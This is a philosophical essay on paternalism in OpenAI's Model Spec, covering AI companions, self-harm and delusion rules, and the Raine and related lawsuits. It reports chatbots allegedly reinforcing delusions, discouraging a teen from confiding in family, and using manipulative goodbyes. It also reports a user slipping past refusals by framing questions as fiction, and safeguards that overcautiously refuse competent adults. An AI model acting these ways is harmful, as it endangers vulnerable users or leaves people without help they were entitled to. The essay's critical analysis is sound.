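Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) designed a stronger test, in longitudinal randomized trials with 3,534 people. They used steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal activity that strengthen or weaken a particular trait, to give some participants a chatbot that sought a relationship and others one that did not. They followed both groups for a month, looking for a pattern known from addiction research, in which how much people "want" something no longer matches how much they "like"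 it.

The researchers found that people enjoyed the relationship-seeking chatbot at first, but over four weeks their enjoyment declined while signs of attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship grew. A month of regular use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health. Moderately relationship-seeking chatbots appealed to people most, which suggests that a company could maximize a chatbot's appeal without building anything as crude as the rejected answers in the Spec.

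This is a problem for the view that people who keep coming back must be getting something good. The falling enjoyment would worry a hedonist, but not a preference theorist who takes wanting at face value. That theorist would be in much the same position with Parfit's drug, which gives no pleasure.

Research on people who already use companions is harder to interpret. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes an August 2026 *Nature Human Behaviour* paper led by Yutong Zhang at Stanford. Users who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, and the association was strongest among those with the fewest people to talk to. Zhang compared the companions to a social snack or even junk food. But people in trouble have more to confide, so the finding does not by itself show that confiding made them worse off.

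There is also evidence of benefit. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person, and more than watching videos. The relief seemed to come largely from feeling heard. This finding is compatible with the month-long trials, because something can cheer a person up each evening without changing their life much. In *Tool or Companion?* (2026), Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira describe a similar split in the wider literature, with short-term improvements in mood and loneliness on one side and reports of emotional dependence and worsening symptoms on the other. They partly blame warm, personal design, which encourages users to treat a tool as a social partner.

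### Adults who choose a companion knowingly

The case for letting adults choose such companions is strongest for people who have few relationships to lose. A housebound woman of 78 who has outlived her friends might spend the evening watching television if she weren't talking to a chatbot. She knows the chatbot is software, she harms nobody, and she will probably feel less lonely for a while. Withholding the affection she has asked for, to protect friendships she no longer has, would make her worse off without helping anyone else.

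A commenter on *ai craziness mitigation efforts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that for some people a chatbot may be the only relationship they can use to build others. Someone who has not had a relaxed conversation in years might practice with ChatGPT before talking to a colleague. In that case, a model that kept its distance would harm the human relationships OpenAI wants to protect.

People whom ChatGPT disappoints may also leave for something worse. In 2025, De Freitas and colleagues found that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with guilt-tripping, neediness or some other manipulative tactic.

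A defender of the rule can grant much of this and still doubt how much anyone knows in advance. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes Vera, a 44-year-old American in a romantic relationship with a customized version of Anthropic's Claude. Vera began by using AI to count the calories in her dogs' food. She said she had not set out to find a companion and "it just kind of happened". She did not choose the relationship beforehand with the consequences in view, though this does not discredit it, since many people in love with a human could say the same.

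A person can fully understand that a chatbot is software and still not know how a year of nightly conversations with it will affect their desire to see other people. Kirk and colleagues give some reason to expect that people will want to keep talking to a chatbot after they stop enjoying it. OpenAI has a financial interest in their wanting to continue, which is another reason to bind the model by a published rule.

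This reply is most convincing for behavior that users never asked for, such as a model declaring its love or disparaging their friends. It is much weaker in the case of the housebound woman. On a careful reading, the rule may hardly affect her, because a chatbot cannot undermine relationships she has no prospect of forming, but a cautious model might not apply it that way.

The hardest cases are adults who still have friends, know the risk and want an exclusive relationship with a chatbot anyway. OpenAI could let them waive the rule, but when they decided a year later whether to renew the waiver, the chatbot would have helped to shape what they wanted. Users could guard against this by telling the model at the start, while they still care about other people, to ask in six months whether they are still seeing their friends. The reminder would then be their own instruction, like the earlier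 request not to order sweets on impulse, and they would still decide what to do about it.

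## Suicide, delusion and mania: where the Spec overrides the user

The rule on real-world ties limits the kind of relationship a model may have with a user, but the model still does most of what the user asks. Another root rule in the October 2025 Model Spec, "Do not encourage self-harm, delusions, or mania", goes further by having the model turn down some ordinary, lawful requests, such as a search for cheap flights, because of what the conversation suggests about the user's state of mind.

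OpenAI bars its models from encouraging or enabling self-harm. The model should tell users that they are not alone and that people can help, and should always advise getting immediate help if they are in imminent danger. It should respond the same way to someone who has not mentioned suicide if the context strongly suggests a credible risk to their life. When a user is experiencing delusions or mania, the model should affirm what they feel without affirming any "ungrounded belief" that might lead to distress. The October 2026 text probably keeps the rule, since Mowshowitz found few practical changes, but its examples may differ from the 2025 ones described here.

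### Rope, newscasters and a flight to Iceland

When a user asks for painless ways to die, the model should refuse, respond with sympathy and suggest a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States. In OpenAI's harder examples, the user's meaning is less clear because they ask for something harmless or don't mention dying.

In one example, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. OpenAI wants the model to express concern for the user's safety and point to professional help and a crisis line. It rejects an answer in which the model sympathizes and then suggests hardware stores and Amazon, because that ignores the implied risk of self-harm. The user might instead be moving out and need the rope to tie a mattress to a car. OpenAI tells the model to choose an acceptable reading of most ambiguous requests and help, but here it prefers the worrying reading,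 presumably because a mistake could be fatal.

The model could also ask the user whether they are thinking about suicide. OpenAI forbids questions about intent that serve only to decide whether to refuse, but this question also gives the user a chance to talk about it. T. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2014 and found none in which asking about suicide had significantly increased suicidal thoughts.

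Another user says that TV newscasters can read their thoughts. The model should neither agree nor flatly contradict them. In the approved answer, it says that minds can find meaningful patterns in coincidences and asks whether there were times when the newscasters didn't mention what the user was thinking. If the user adds that this is stressing them out and asks why the newscasters might be targeting them, that question is no longer enough. The model should decline to offer reasons, such as the hidden microphones and satellites listed in the worst answer. It should say that such experiences can be a symptom of stress and suggest talking to a clinician or someone they trust.

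In the Iceland example, the user says they feel incredible after two nights without sleep and are getting closer to "universal truths". They ask for the cheapest direct flights tomorrow so they can see the Northern Lights and "connect the final dots". In the approved answer, the model acknowledges their energy, says they may be making a big decision impulsively, and encourages them to rest and talk to a professional or a loved one, without looking for flights. In the rejected answer, it celebrates the "flow-state" and lists flights.

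The rejected answer has two faults, cheering the user on and helping with flights, so the example doesn't show whether OpenAI would accept a calm warning followed by a list of fares. Looking up a fare commits the user to nothing, but a purchased ticket may be hard to cancel, because the American rule allowing free cancellation within 24 hours covers only flights at least a week away. A model could reasonably search for flights and still refuse to book one. OpenAI seems to think that even a list of fares would help the user carry out the plan.

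A separate section, on supporting users in mental health discussions, includes a user who hates being fat and asks how to starve without others noticing. That section has only user-level authority, but the root ban on enabling self-harm would presumably still cover advice on starvation. In the approved answer, the model says that the user's feelings are valid, that starving in secret is neither healthy nor sustainable, and that it could suggest "alternative ways to get to what you want". The last phrase is risky because a user who is already dangerously thin wants to lose more weight, and even a safer diet would be the wrong thing to offer them.

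The same section also rules out some cautious responses. If someone says they might kill themselves, the model breaks the rule by merely saying that it isn't a therapist and giving a hotline number, by listing things worth living for, or by changing the subject. OpenAI says the model should never quit such a conversation.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the October 2025 changes

Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* gives the title of the February 2025 version of the rule as "Do not encourage self-harm". OpenAI added delusions and mania to the rule later that year, after a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

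Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on August 26. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleges that ChatGPT was defectively designed, that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers, and that the company was negligent. *Litigation Case Study*, by the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that advised the family's lawyers, gives the parents' account of Adam's conversations with ChatGPT. They say that he started out using it for homework, that it mentioned suicide six times as often as he did, and that it discouraged him from confiding in his family.

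Fortune (2025) also reported an allegation that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety. The allegation faults OpenAI for not doing something the Spec forbids, since the Spec tells models never to quit a conversation about mental health. Ending the conversation may leave a suicidal boy with nobody to talk to, but continuing it gives the model more chances to say something harmful. OpenAI's approach can work only if the model stays reliable throughout the conversation.

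OpenAI admitted this weakness in *Helping people when they need it most*, published on the day of the lawsuit. It said that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. It also gave an example close to the Iceland one, in which a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels invincible and believes they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might mistake this for play and reinforce it by asking curious questions. OpenAI was working on an update that would have the model explain the dangers of sleep deprivation and recommend rest.

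On October 3, OpenAI released an update it had developed with more than 170 mental health experts. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. OpenAI published the addendum and the new Spec on October 27.

On the same day, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users are in distress. In a given week, about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, these percentages amount to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI cautioned that when events are this rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the totals considerably. The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse, since some people in any large population are in crisis.

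OpenAI answered the Raine complaint in November. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports its defense that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) promises to argue such cases with care and respect for the people involved. The referrals are evidence that a safeguard was working, but they don't rebut the allegation about the other messages. OpenAI's own rule requires a model both to encourage people to get help and to avoid enabling self-harm, and a model can do the first but fail at the second in the same conversation.

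### The later lawsuits

More families and users sued in November 2025. Several of the suits concerned adults, so teen protections would not have helped. Zane Shamblin was 23 when he died, and Allan Brooks, a Canadian in his late forties, says ChatGPT persuaded him that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California court considered a petition to coordinate these suits with Raine's and others, so that one judge could manage them together.

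Another case, in federal court, concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025), a running record of the case, notes that in April 2026 a judge let his estate's suit proceed even though his mother's estate was suing in state court. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a separate suit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

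The number of cases grew quickly in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs who sued in a single week. The states filed separately, but their complaints share lawyers and long passages of text. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents some of the families, announced three new suits in San Francisco that week, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon.

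In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Habib's father said that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, and that it led the boy to believe someone of his character was bound to suffer. If so, the belief was more like a gloomy philosophy than a delusion. A model can challenge the claim that a newscaster reads minds by asking for counterexamples, but this is harder with the claim that sensitive people suffer, which is partly true and has thoughtful defenders.

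At the start of December 2026, the families were still in court in San Francisco over whether OpenAI could be held liable. Most of what the public knows about the conversations therefore comes from the families or OpenAI, not from a court's findings.

### Mill's bridge and the state of excitement

A soft paternalist can defend most of the rule. If the user who thinks that newscasters can read minds confronted a presenter or stopped leaving the house, they would be acting on a false belief, like Mill's man crossing a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe.

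Mill added a limit that people quote less often. If the danger is only possible, he thought, the man himself must decide whether crossing is worth the risk, and others may warn him but not stop him. He made an exception for children, for the delirious, and for anyone in a state of "excitement or absorption incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty". This exception describes the Iceland user almost exactly. Without it, Mill would allow only a warning, because a trip to Iceland is merely risky. It applies only if two sleepless nights and talk of universal truths show that the user can't reflect properly.

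Suicide is harder to fit to the example. The man on the bridge doesn't want to fall, but a suicidal person may understand exactly what will happen and want it. To treat the two alike, a soft paternalist has to argue that the wish to die usually comes from a disturbed or temporary state. There is good evidence that such states often pass. In 2002, David Owens and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of people who had gone to hospital after harming themselves. At most about 2 percent had died by suicide a year later, and somewhat more than 5 percent after nine years or longer. These rates are far higher than in the general population, but most of these people did not die by suicide.

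Evidence also suggests that people who have been through mania want others to intervene. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) surveyed 565 people with bipolar disorder in Britain about self-binding directives, documents in which a person asks in advance for treatment during a future episode even if they refuse it at the time. Eighty-two percent supported the idea, and the most common reason they gave was that their thinking became distorted when they were ill. The Iceland user might therefore be grateful a month later. A person with this history could also tell ChatGPT while well, "If I stop sleeping and start booking trips, slow me down", and the model would then be following an instruction.

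### Judging competence from a few lines of text

Soft paternalists need a way to tell who is impaired. When doctors decide whether a patient is competent to make a decision, they usually assess whether the patient can express a choice, understand the relevant facts, appreciate that the facts apply to them, and reason about the options. Competence is specific to a decision, so someone may be competent to choose dinner but not to consent to surgery. Under the law in England and Wales, an unwise decision is not enough to show that a person lacks capacity.

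The Iceland user has expressed a choice and evidently understands that flights cost money. If they lack anything, it is the ability to appreciate their own condition. A doctor would ask how long this had been going on, whether it had happened before, and what the user would do for money if the trip went badly. A model could ask the same questions. Feinberg allowed interference for long enough to find out whether a choice is voluntary, but in the approved answer the model interferes without asking anything that would help it find out.

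Even if the model knew a user's diagnosis, that would not establish whether the user was competent to decide. Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum reported in 1995 that about half of the patients in their study hospitalized with schizophrenia, and about a quarter of those hospitalized with depression, were impaired in at least one of the abilities they measured. But the study concerned decisions about treatment, and depression might affect a wish to die more than it affects a choice of medicine.

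Predicting suicide is difficult even for professionals. Joseph Franklin and colleagues (2017) combined 365 studies from half a century of research and found that the known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behavior only slightly better than chance. Recognizing that someone is in distress now is easier than predicting what they will do next year, but experts still disagree about it. Clinicians who graded model answers in difficult mental health conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time.

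A model can't see the user's face, hear their voice or read their medical record, and it often has only one message to judge by. But it has some advantages over a clinic. It may be available at three in the morning, and its memory may show that someone who usually writes short, dry messages has sent forty ecstatic ones since midnight. By May 2026, OpenAI was working on how ChatGPT uses context in sensitive conversations. More context should reduce both kinds of mistake, but a model can get it only by monitoring its users' moods more closely.

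### What each kind of mistake costs

A suicidal person may die if a model treats them as an ordinary customer. The opposite mistake, treating an ordinary customer as suicidal, annoys or insults the customer and leaves them without an answer. It is likely to be far more common, even though the first mistake is so much worse that almost any amount of caution may seem justified to prevent it.

Suppose a million people use ChatGPT in a week and 0.15 percent of them, or 1,500, are at risk of suicide. Suppose also that a detector flags 90 percent of those at risk and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

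| | At risk | Not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 |

Only about 12 percent of the flagged users are at risk, although the detector is right about 99 percent of the time.

Whether the model should respond cautiously to a flagged user also depends on how much good this does. Let *p* be the chance that the user is at risk, *L* the loss if they die, *e* the chance that a cautious answer prevents the death, and *c* the cost of that answer to someone who didn't need it. Caution is worthwhile when

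*p* × *e* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

If a death is a million times as bad as one needless referral, and a cautious answer saves one at-risk person in 100,000, then *e* × *L* is 10*c*. The model should then be cautious whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent, which narrowly includes the flagged group at 12 percent.

All of these numbers except the 0.15 percent are invented, but the formula shows what can change the result. If the model adds its concern to a full answer instead of replacing it, a needless warning might do a tenth as much harm. The threshold then drops to about 1 percent, if the warning works equally well. It probably would for the rope request, since people already know that hardware stores sell rope and refusing to name a store protects nobody. OpenAI could therefore have the model express concern more often if the model withheld less. This doesn't apply to questions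 about methods of suicide, where the information itself is dangerous.

### Adults who say the safeguards misread them

In September 2025, OpenAI began automatically switching sensitive or emotional conversations to models it considered better at handling them. Many paying users objected that they had chosen GPT-4o but got a more guarded model when they mentioned grief or a bad day, and some complained that OpenAI was treating them like children. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, replied that the switches were temporary and applied to individual messages, and that users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT.

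Altman conceded part of the complaint in October, writing that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful for many people without mental health problems. His admission shows that OpenAI took this drawback seriously, but not how often the safeguards were wrong. Angry posts can't show that either, because people who received a helpful referral had little reason to complain online.

Interviews provide some evidence of how users experience mistaken or clumsy safeguards. Steven Siddals and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used AI chatbots for their mental health. Most described good experiences, but some said they felt rejected when the chatbot fell back on a safety script at a time when they needed help. Interviews with 19 volunteers can't show how common this is. If it happens often, excessive caution harms some people who really are at risk, and they may say less the next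 time.

Clinicians can reply that a few awkward conversations are acceptable if they help avoid missed warnings, and that people who died after a missed warning can't complain about it. OpenAI's written rules require the model to respond to indirect signs of danger, but they also treat a bare referral as a violation. Under these rules, an adult who writes "My father died and I can't stop crying" should get a conversation about her father, not just a hotline number.

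### Competent adults and assisted dying

The root rule makes no exception for a competent adult who has thought carefully and wants to die, so on its face it is hard paternalism.

A 71-year-old woman in Oregon with terminal cancer might ask an OpenAI model about assisted dying, which has been legal there since 1997 for competent adults whom two doctors expect to die within six months. Under state law, such a death is not suicide, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it treats such a death as self-harm. If she asks who qualifies, or how to raise the subject with her doctor, the model can presumably explain, since OpenAI wants its models to discuss the laws and arguments on euthanasia. If she says that she has decided to go ahead, she may get the response OpenAI designed for people in crisis, which tells her that she is not alone. She may find that patronizing after months of discussing the decision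 with her family.

Altman seemed open to treating terminally ill adults differently. In September 2025, he told the interviewer Tucker Carlson that he could imagine ChatGPT laying out their options where assisted dying is legal, though he did not want it to advocate for them. He added that he was thinking on the spot and might change his mind. The self-harm rule in the Spec that OpenAI released the following month did not mention assisted dying.

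OpenAI can argue that refusing to describe methods does her very little harm, because she can get help from doctors, who can examine her and confirm that she is competent. It can also deny that the refusal is paternalistic. The model can't distinguish her from a desperate person who has learned what to say, so it gives them both the same answer to protect the desperate person. Similarly, a hotel that locks its swimming pool at night because some guests get drunk isn't judging what is good for its sober guests.

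This argument works for ChatGPT but less well for a hospice that builds an assistant for patients whose competence its doctors have already assessed. OpenAI lets a hospital lift the rule on definitive medical advice but doesn't let a hospice lift the one on self-harm, even though the hospice has the information the model lacks. OpenAI may have other reasons for this, since developers can lie too, and helping someone die is a crime in most places. But if OpenAI's only worry were that it can't recognize competent adults, it could leave the decision to organizations that can.

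The World Medical Association's Declaration of Malta sets a similar limit for doctors, telling them not to force-feed a hunger striker who is competent and has freely refused food. The eating-disorder example also involves starvation, but there the user's hatred of their own body and wish for secrecy suggest an illness. A prisoner on hunger strike might ask what to expect in the third week. Prison doctors routinely explain this, but a model that responded only to the plan to starve might refuse to answer.

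Some philosophers would defend applying the rule even to a competent adult. Mill thought the law should not enforce a contract in which a person sells himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all future freedom. Suicide also ends every later choice. The comparison is imperfect, because a slave still has wishes that other people override, whereas a dead person has none. The argument is also too broad for OpenAI's purposes, since it would count against assisted dying in Oregon, on which OpenAI wants its models to stay neutral.

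### Fiction about suicide

In his September 2025 essay on teen safety, Altman used suicide to explain where an adult's freedom ends. By default, he wrote, a model should not give instructions for suicide, but it should help an adult write a story that depicts one. The distinction is sensible in principle, because fiction such as *Anna Karenina* can show what despair is like without helping anyone die. A model can leave the technical detail out of such a story, much as it leaves the explicit parts out of the Spec's train story.

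A person in danger can present a real plan as fiction. The Raines allege that their son got around ChatGPT's refusals by saying his questions were for a story. A model that follows Altman's distinction should still have refused to give instructions, because a fictional frame doesn't make them any less usable. A request that doesn't ask for instructions is harder to handle, such as when a man asks for a short story about a character who shares his job, his divorce and his daughter's name, and who decides to die on Sunday.

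Independent tests suggest models have improved at recognizing an obvious crisis but still have trouble with requests like his. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 versions of models from OpenAI and other companies. More than 30 clinical experts helped define what to look for. Results from August 2026 showed that recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2 to 36 percent of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 percent for GPT-4o and two of its contemporaries. Transluce reached the older models only through the developer interface, so ChatGPT users may have had somewhat different experiences with them.

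Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still write fiction about suicide when the details suggested that the story was about the user, and they occasionally helped write farewell letters to the user's family. Transluce calls the fiction a gray area. Whether a model should help with a farewell letter depends heavily on who is asking. The woman in Oregon may want help writing to her grandchildren more than anything else from ChatGPT, and a model trained to treat every farewell letter as an emergency would refuse her.

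## Which theory of well-being fits the seven cases

The employee with the resignation letter, the man with the empty evenings and the terminally ill woman in Oregon all know what they want, yet OpenAI's rules treat them very differently. The table compares the seven cases, using the authority levels from October 2025. OpenAI reorganized the rules a year later, so some of these levels may have changed.

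| Case | What the user wants | What the model should do | Authority level | Can the user waive the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco company | A business plan | Write it without demanding an ethical justification | Root | No, but a user who wants moral criticism can ask for it |
| Erotica | An explicit story | Write the story without the explicit parts | System | No, only OpenAI can lift the ban |
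| Resignation | A letter for tomorrow | Mention the savings goal, then do as the user decides | Guideline | Yes, even by implication |
| Fentanyl | To know whether using it twice a week is bad | Explain the dangers without judging, and suggest help | Guideline | Yes, even by implication |
| Flattery | Praise, apparently | Give an honest assessment | User | Yes, but only explicitly |
| Attachment | A chatbot in place of friends | Be kind, but do nothing that weakens ties to other people | Root | No |
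| Suicide, delusion and mania | A method, agreement with a false belief, or a flight | Decline, sympathize and point to help | Root | No |

OpenAI can't be setting its rules' authority levels simply by how bad each choice is for the person who makes it. Fentanyl can kill a user, but the rule about warning them is only a guideline (a separate root rule covers detailed instructions for dangerous activities). An explicit story does an adult little or no harm, yet no adult can waive the ban. OpenAI doesn't always defer to adults either, since the last two rules bind even a competent adult who objects.

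### What is good for people, and who decides

Preference-satisfaction theory is about what is good for a person, and anti-paternalism is about when others may interfere, so someone can hold either view without the other. The two are easy to confuse because many opponents of paternalism also think that a good life consists in getting what one wants.

Suppose four designers each build a scheduling assistant, and a user asks each assistant to cancel a hiking weekend with friends so she can stay home and play a video game.

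| | The designer thinks her good is whatever she prefers | The designer thinks some things are good for her regardless |
|---|---|---|
| **Would interfere** | The assistant keeps the booking, because she has regretted every earlier cancellation and the trip would satisfy more of her preferences | The assistant keeps the booking, because friendship and exercise are good for her even if she would never miss them |
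| **Would not interfere** | The assistant cancels. The designer expects her to regret it but thinks the decision is hers | The assistant cancels. The designer thinks she is giving up something valuable but that the decision is hers |

None of the four designers is inconsistent. To get from a view about her good to a decision about her booking, each needs a further premise. Let *G* be how much better off she would be if the assistant overrode her, and let *t* be the smallest gain that would justify overriding her. A designer interferes when

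*G* > *t*

A theory of well-being gives a value for *G*, and a view about liberty gives a value for *t*. Suppose preference theorists put *G* at 5 and objective-list theorists put it at 8. Both groups interfere if *t* is zero, and neither does if *t* is 20. A strict anti-paternalist sets *t* at infinity for any voluntary choice. A soft paternalist does the same but sets *t* much lower when the choice is not voluntary.

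The two values are somewhat related in practice. On a preference theory, *G* is lower if she hates being overruled. If her good were whatever she most wants at this moment, *G* could hardly ever be positive unless she was mistaken about the means, so interference would be pointless rather than wrong. That probably explains why the two views often go together. But the link no longer holds if her preferences conflict, as most people's do.

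### Actual preferences

The simplest account of OpenAI's rules is that people are better off when they get what they actually want. In the 2025 text, OpenAI describes its model as fundamentally a tool and says it aims to maximize users' autonomy and their ability to customize the tool "according to their needs". Four of the seven cases fit this account easily. The founder gets the plan, the employee gets the letter after one remark, the fentanyl user can tell the model to skip the warnings, and the writer can get pure praise by asking. The default against flattery fits too, because false praise makes the writer less likely to get what she wants.

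The ban on erotica doesn't count against this account. OpenAI has never argued that explicit stories are bad for adults, so we can't infer from the ban what OpenAI thinks is good for them.

An actual-preference theorist can answer the apparent counterexamples of mania and suicide by counting preferences over a whole life. A month after the flight to Iceland, the user may want the money back, and in the years after a suicidal crisis most people will have thousands of wishes that they could only have by surviving. Together, these later preferences can outweigh what the person wants tonight. But by the same reasoning, a model that expected the user to regret resigning for years would have a reason to withhold the resignation letter, which OpenAI tells it to write.

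The attachment rule is harder for this account to explain. The rule protects users' desire for human company, but a man who has lost that desire doesn't lack anything he wants.

### Informed preferences

Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the October 2026 text on what users would want with better information and more time to think. This is very close to the standard philosophical definition of an informed preference, and it covers cases that the simpler account handles badly. The Iceland user would probably choose differently after a night's sleep, and the fentanyl user may not know how much the strength of pills varies.

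But OpenAI lets users waive most of these protections just by saying so. Someone who writes "I know the risks" about fentanyl gets no more warnings, even if they don't know the risks. If informed preferences were what mattered, the model would need to check whether they did. It would also sometimes have to tell a novelist who asked only for praise about problems with her ending, because she would want to know if she were informed.

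An informed-preference theorist has a good reply, which is that people need not make decisions by consulting a theory of what makes a life go well. A model that quizzed people on their knowledge would insult most of them and misjudge many, so taking their word could satisfy more informed preferences in the long run than checking would.

This reply depends on models being poor judges of what people would want. Suppose a model could predict with 95 percent accuracy which users would regret sending an angry email. Checking with those users first would then do much more good than harm, and so might quietly holding the email back until morning. OpenAI's passage rules out holding it back however accurate the model is, since a model may mention the likely regret but may not act on it. The passage seems to have the model consider people's informed preferences when deciding what to tell them, but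 follow their actual decisions when it acts.

### Autonomy as a right

Joel Feinberg's view explains that division better. In *Harm to Self*, he argued that competent adults have a kind of sovereignty over their own lives, much like a nation's over its territory. A nation doesn't lose its independence by governing itself badly, and even a small invasion violates it. Feinberg thought a person's right to decide about their own life likewise takes priority over their own good when the two conflict. That right doesn't depend on whether the decision is wise or on any theory of well-being.

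On this account, a user can waive a warning just by saying so, because the user has the authority to waive it. The rule on delusions and mania also fits, since Feinberg's right covers only choices that are voluntary enough. Most of the rule on suicide fits too, but its application to the woman in Oregon does not.

However, Feinberg was writing about the limits of the criminal law, and a right against interference is much weaker than a right to assistance. The state would violate the tobacco founder's sovereignty by locking up people who write business plans, but a consultant would not violate it by declining the job. OpenAI tells its models to help the founder, which a right against interference doesn't require. That right also doesn't explain why the model should mention the down payment to the employee. Concern for the user's good is the obvious candidate to explain why the model should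 volunteer anything.

The 2025 text supports the same conclusion. OpenAI aims to prevent serious harm "to users or others", while Mill and Feinberg would mostly have limited that aim to harm to others. A defender can reply that OpenAI means users who don't know what they are doing. That explains the case of mania, but not that of an adult who knows the risks of an exclusive relationship with a chatbot and wants one.

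Strictly, the attachment rule doesn't violate this adult's sovereignty either, because nobody has a right to have a chatbot say it loves them. So Feinberg's principle permits the rule but gives no reason for it.

### Goods that count regardless of desire

The rule on real-world ties is easy to explain if human relationships are good for people whether or not they want them. The 2025 text's assumptions about users' goals also look like an objective list of goods that includes learning, truth-seeking and self-improvement. A mixed theorist accepts that satisfying people's preferences usually benefits them, but adds some objective goods like these.

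A user can override most of these goods simply by objecting. If accurate self-knowledge is good for the retired poet regardless of what he wants, it is odd that he can override it with one sentence. The mixed theorist can reply that autonomy is also on the list and usually outweighs the other goods, and that only life and human relationships are important enough to outweigh it. This explanation fits the table, but with the right weights it would fit almost any pattern. OpenAI has published no weights, and its documents don't explain why friendship should rank so far above knowledge.

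Parfit suggested a more interesting mixture at the end of the appendix in which he sorted the theories. Perhaps neither side is right alone, he wrote, and what is good for people is to have such things as knowledge and mutual love while strongly wanting them. Pleasure in worthless things would then count for little, and so would worthwhile things that a person doesn't care about. Because this view makes wanting part of the good, it would explain the strangest feature of the attachment rule, its protection of the *desire* for relationships. A man who has stopped wanting friends has lost half of what made friendship good for him, and company alone won't restore it.

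The October 2026 revisions count against the mixed reading. OpenAI now ties encouragement of human relationships to the user's own goals, and Mowshowitz reports that it dropped kindness and the section on loving humanity. If OpenAI was working from a list of goods, it has since removed some and made another depend on what the user wants.

### Human agency and care in the current text

Facilitating human agency, one of the five values that OpenAI adopted in October 2026, could still be a good of this kind. According to Newsroom America's summary, OpenAI defines it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The fentanyl answer helps someone understand why street drugs vary so much, the note about the down payment helps someone choose, and the finished letter helps someone act. A model can help with one of these at the expense of another. If it did all forty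 of a student's algebra problems, she could get on with her evening, but she would understand no more algebra than before.

OpenAI says little about how to weigh these against each other. Support for agency is only a default, and Constantin reports firm limits only where people need protection, so the student can presumably still ask for just the answers.

Feinberg distinguished four things that people call autonomy: the capacity to govern oneself, the condition of actually doing so, an ideal of character, and the sovereign right to decide. OpenAI's word "strengthening" fits the capacity and the condition, which come in degrees, but not the right, which the student has in full no matter how little algebra she knows. A company that wanted only to respect that right would have no reason to strengthen her autonomy.

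Care, the other value that bears on people's good, has less to do with affection than its name suggests. It involves attention to people's circumstances, respect for norms and reliable work, all of which a good surveyor could show without feeling affection for clients. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue. He thinks the contrast has, if anything, widened.

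A benevolent person has to think about what is good for others, whereas someone following rules can often leave that question to whoever wrote the rules. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude is meant to weigh users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, while avoiding paternalism. The constitution therefore needs an idea of flourishing more than OpenAI's text does.

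### Is agency good in itself?

Suppose there are two ways to fix a user's broken spreadsheet. They take equally long and she likes them equally, but only the second leaves her able to fix the next spreadsheet herself. If she will meet more broken spreadsheets, the second way is better whether agency is valued as a means or for its own sake. If she is retiring tomorrow and will never open another, valuing agency only as a means gives no reason to prefer the second way. Someone who still prefers it must think that being capable is good for her even when she has no use for it.

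A more serious test is a user who asks ChatGPT to decide everything, including what to cook, whom to date and how to answer his mother. He always does as it suggests and is perfectly content. If agency is only a means to what people want, he lacks nothing as long as the advice is good. Mill would have disagreed. In the chapter of *On Liberty* titled "Of Individuality, as One of the Elements of Well-Being", he argued that people who let others choose their plan of life need no faculty beyond imitation. He also thought that the power to choose, like a muscle, weakens without use. This second argument also appeals to preference theorists, because the user will need his own judgment when the advice is bad.

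A third possibility is that agency matters without being a benefit to the person who has it. Amartya Sen argued in his Dewey Lectures (1985) that people have goals besides their own well-being and that the freedom to pursue those goals counts separately. A nurse who asks ChatGPT to plan her journey to an epidemic may know that going will be bad for her, yet a model that respects her agency should plan it. The philosopher Mark Overvold showed in 1980 that a simple preference theory cannot count such a choice as a sacrifice. If her good is whatever she most wants on the whole, and she most wants to go, then going is best for her and she sacrifices nothing. OpenAI describes faithfulness to human intent as helping people pursue what matters to them, which is different from making them better off because other people also matter to them.

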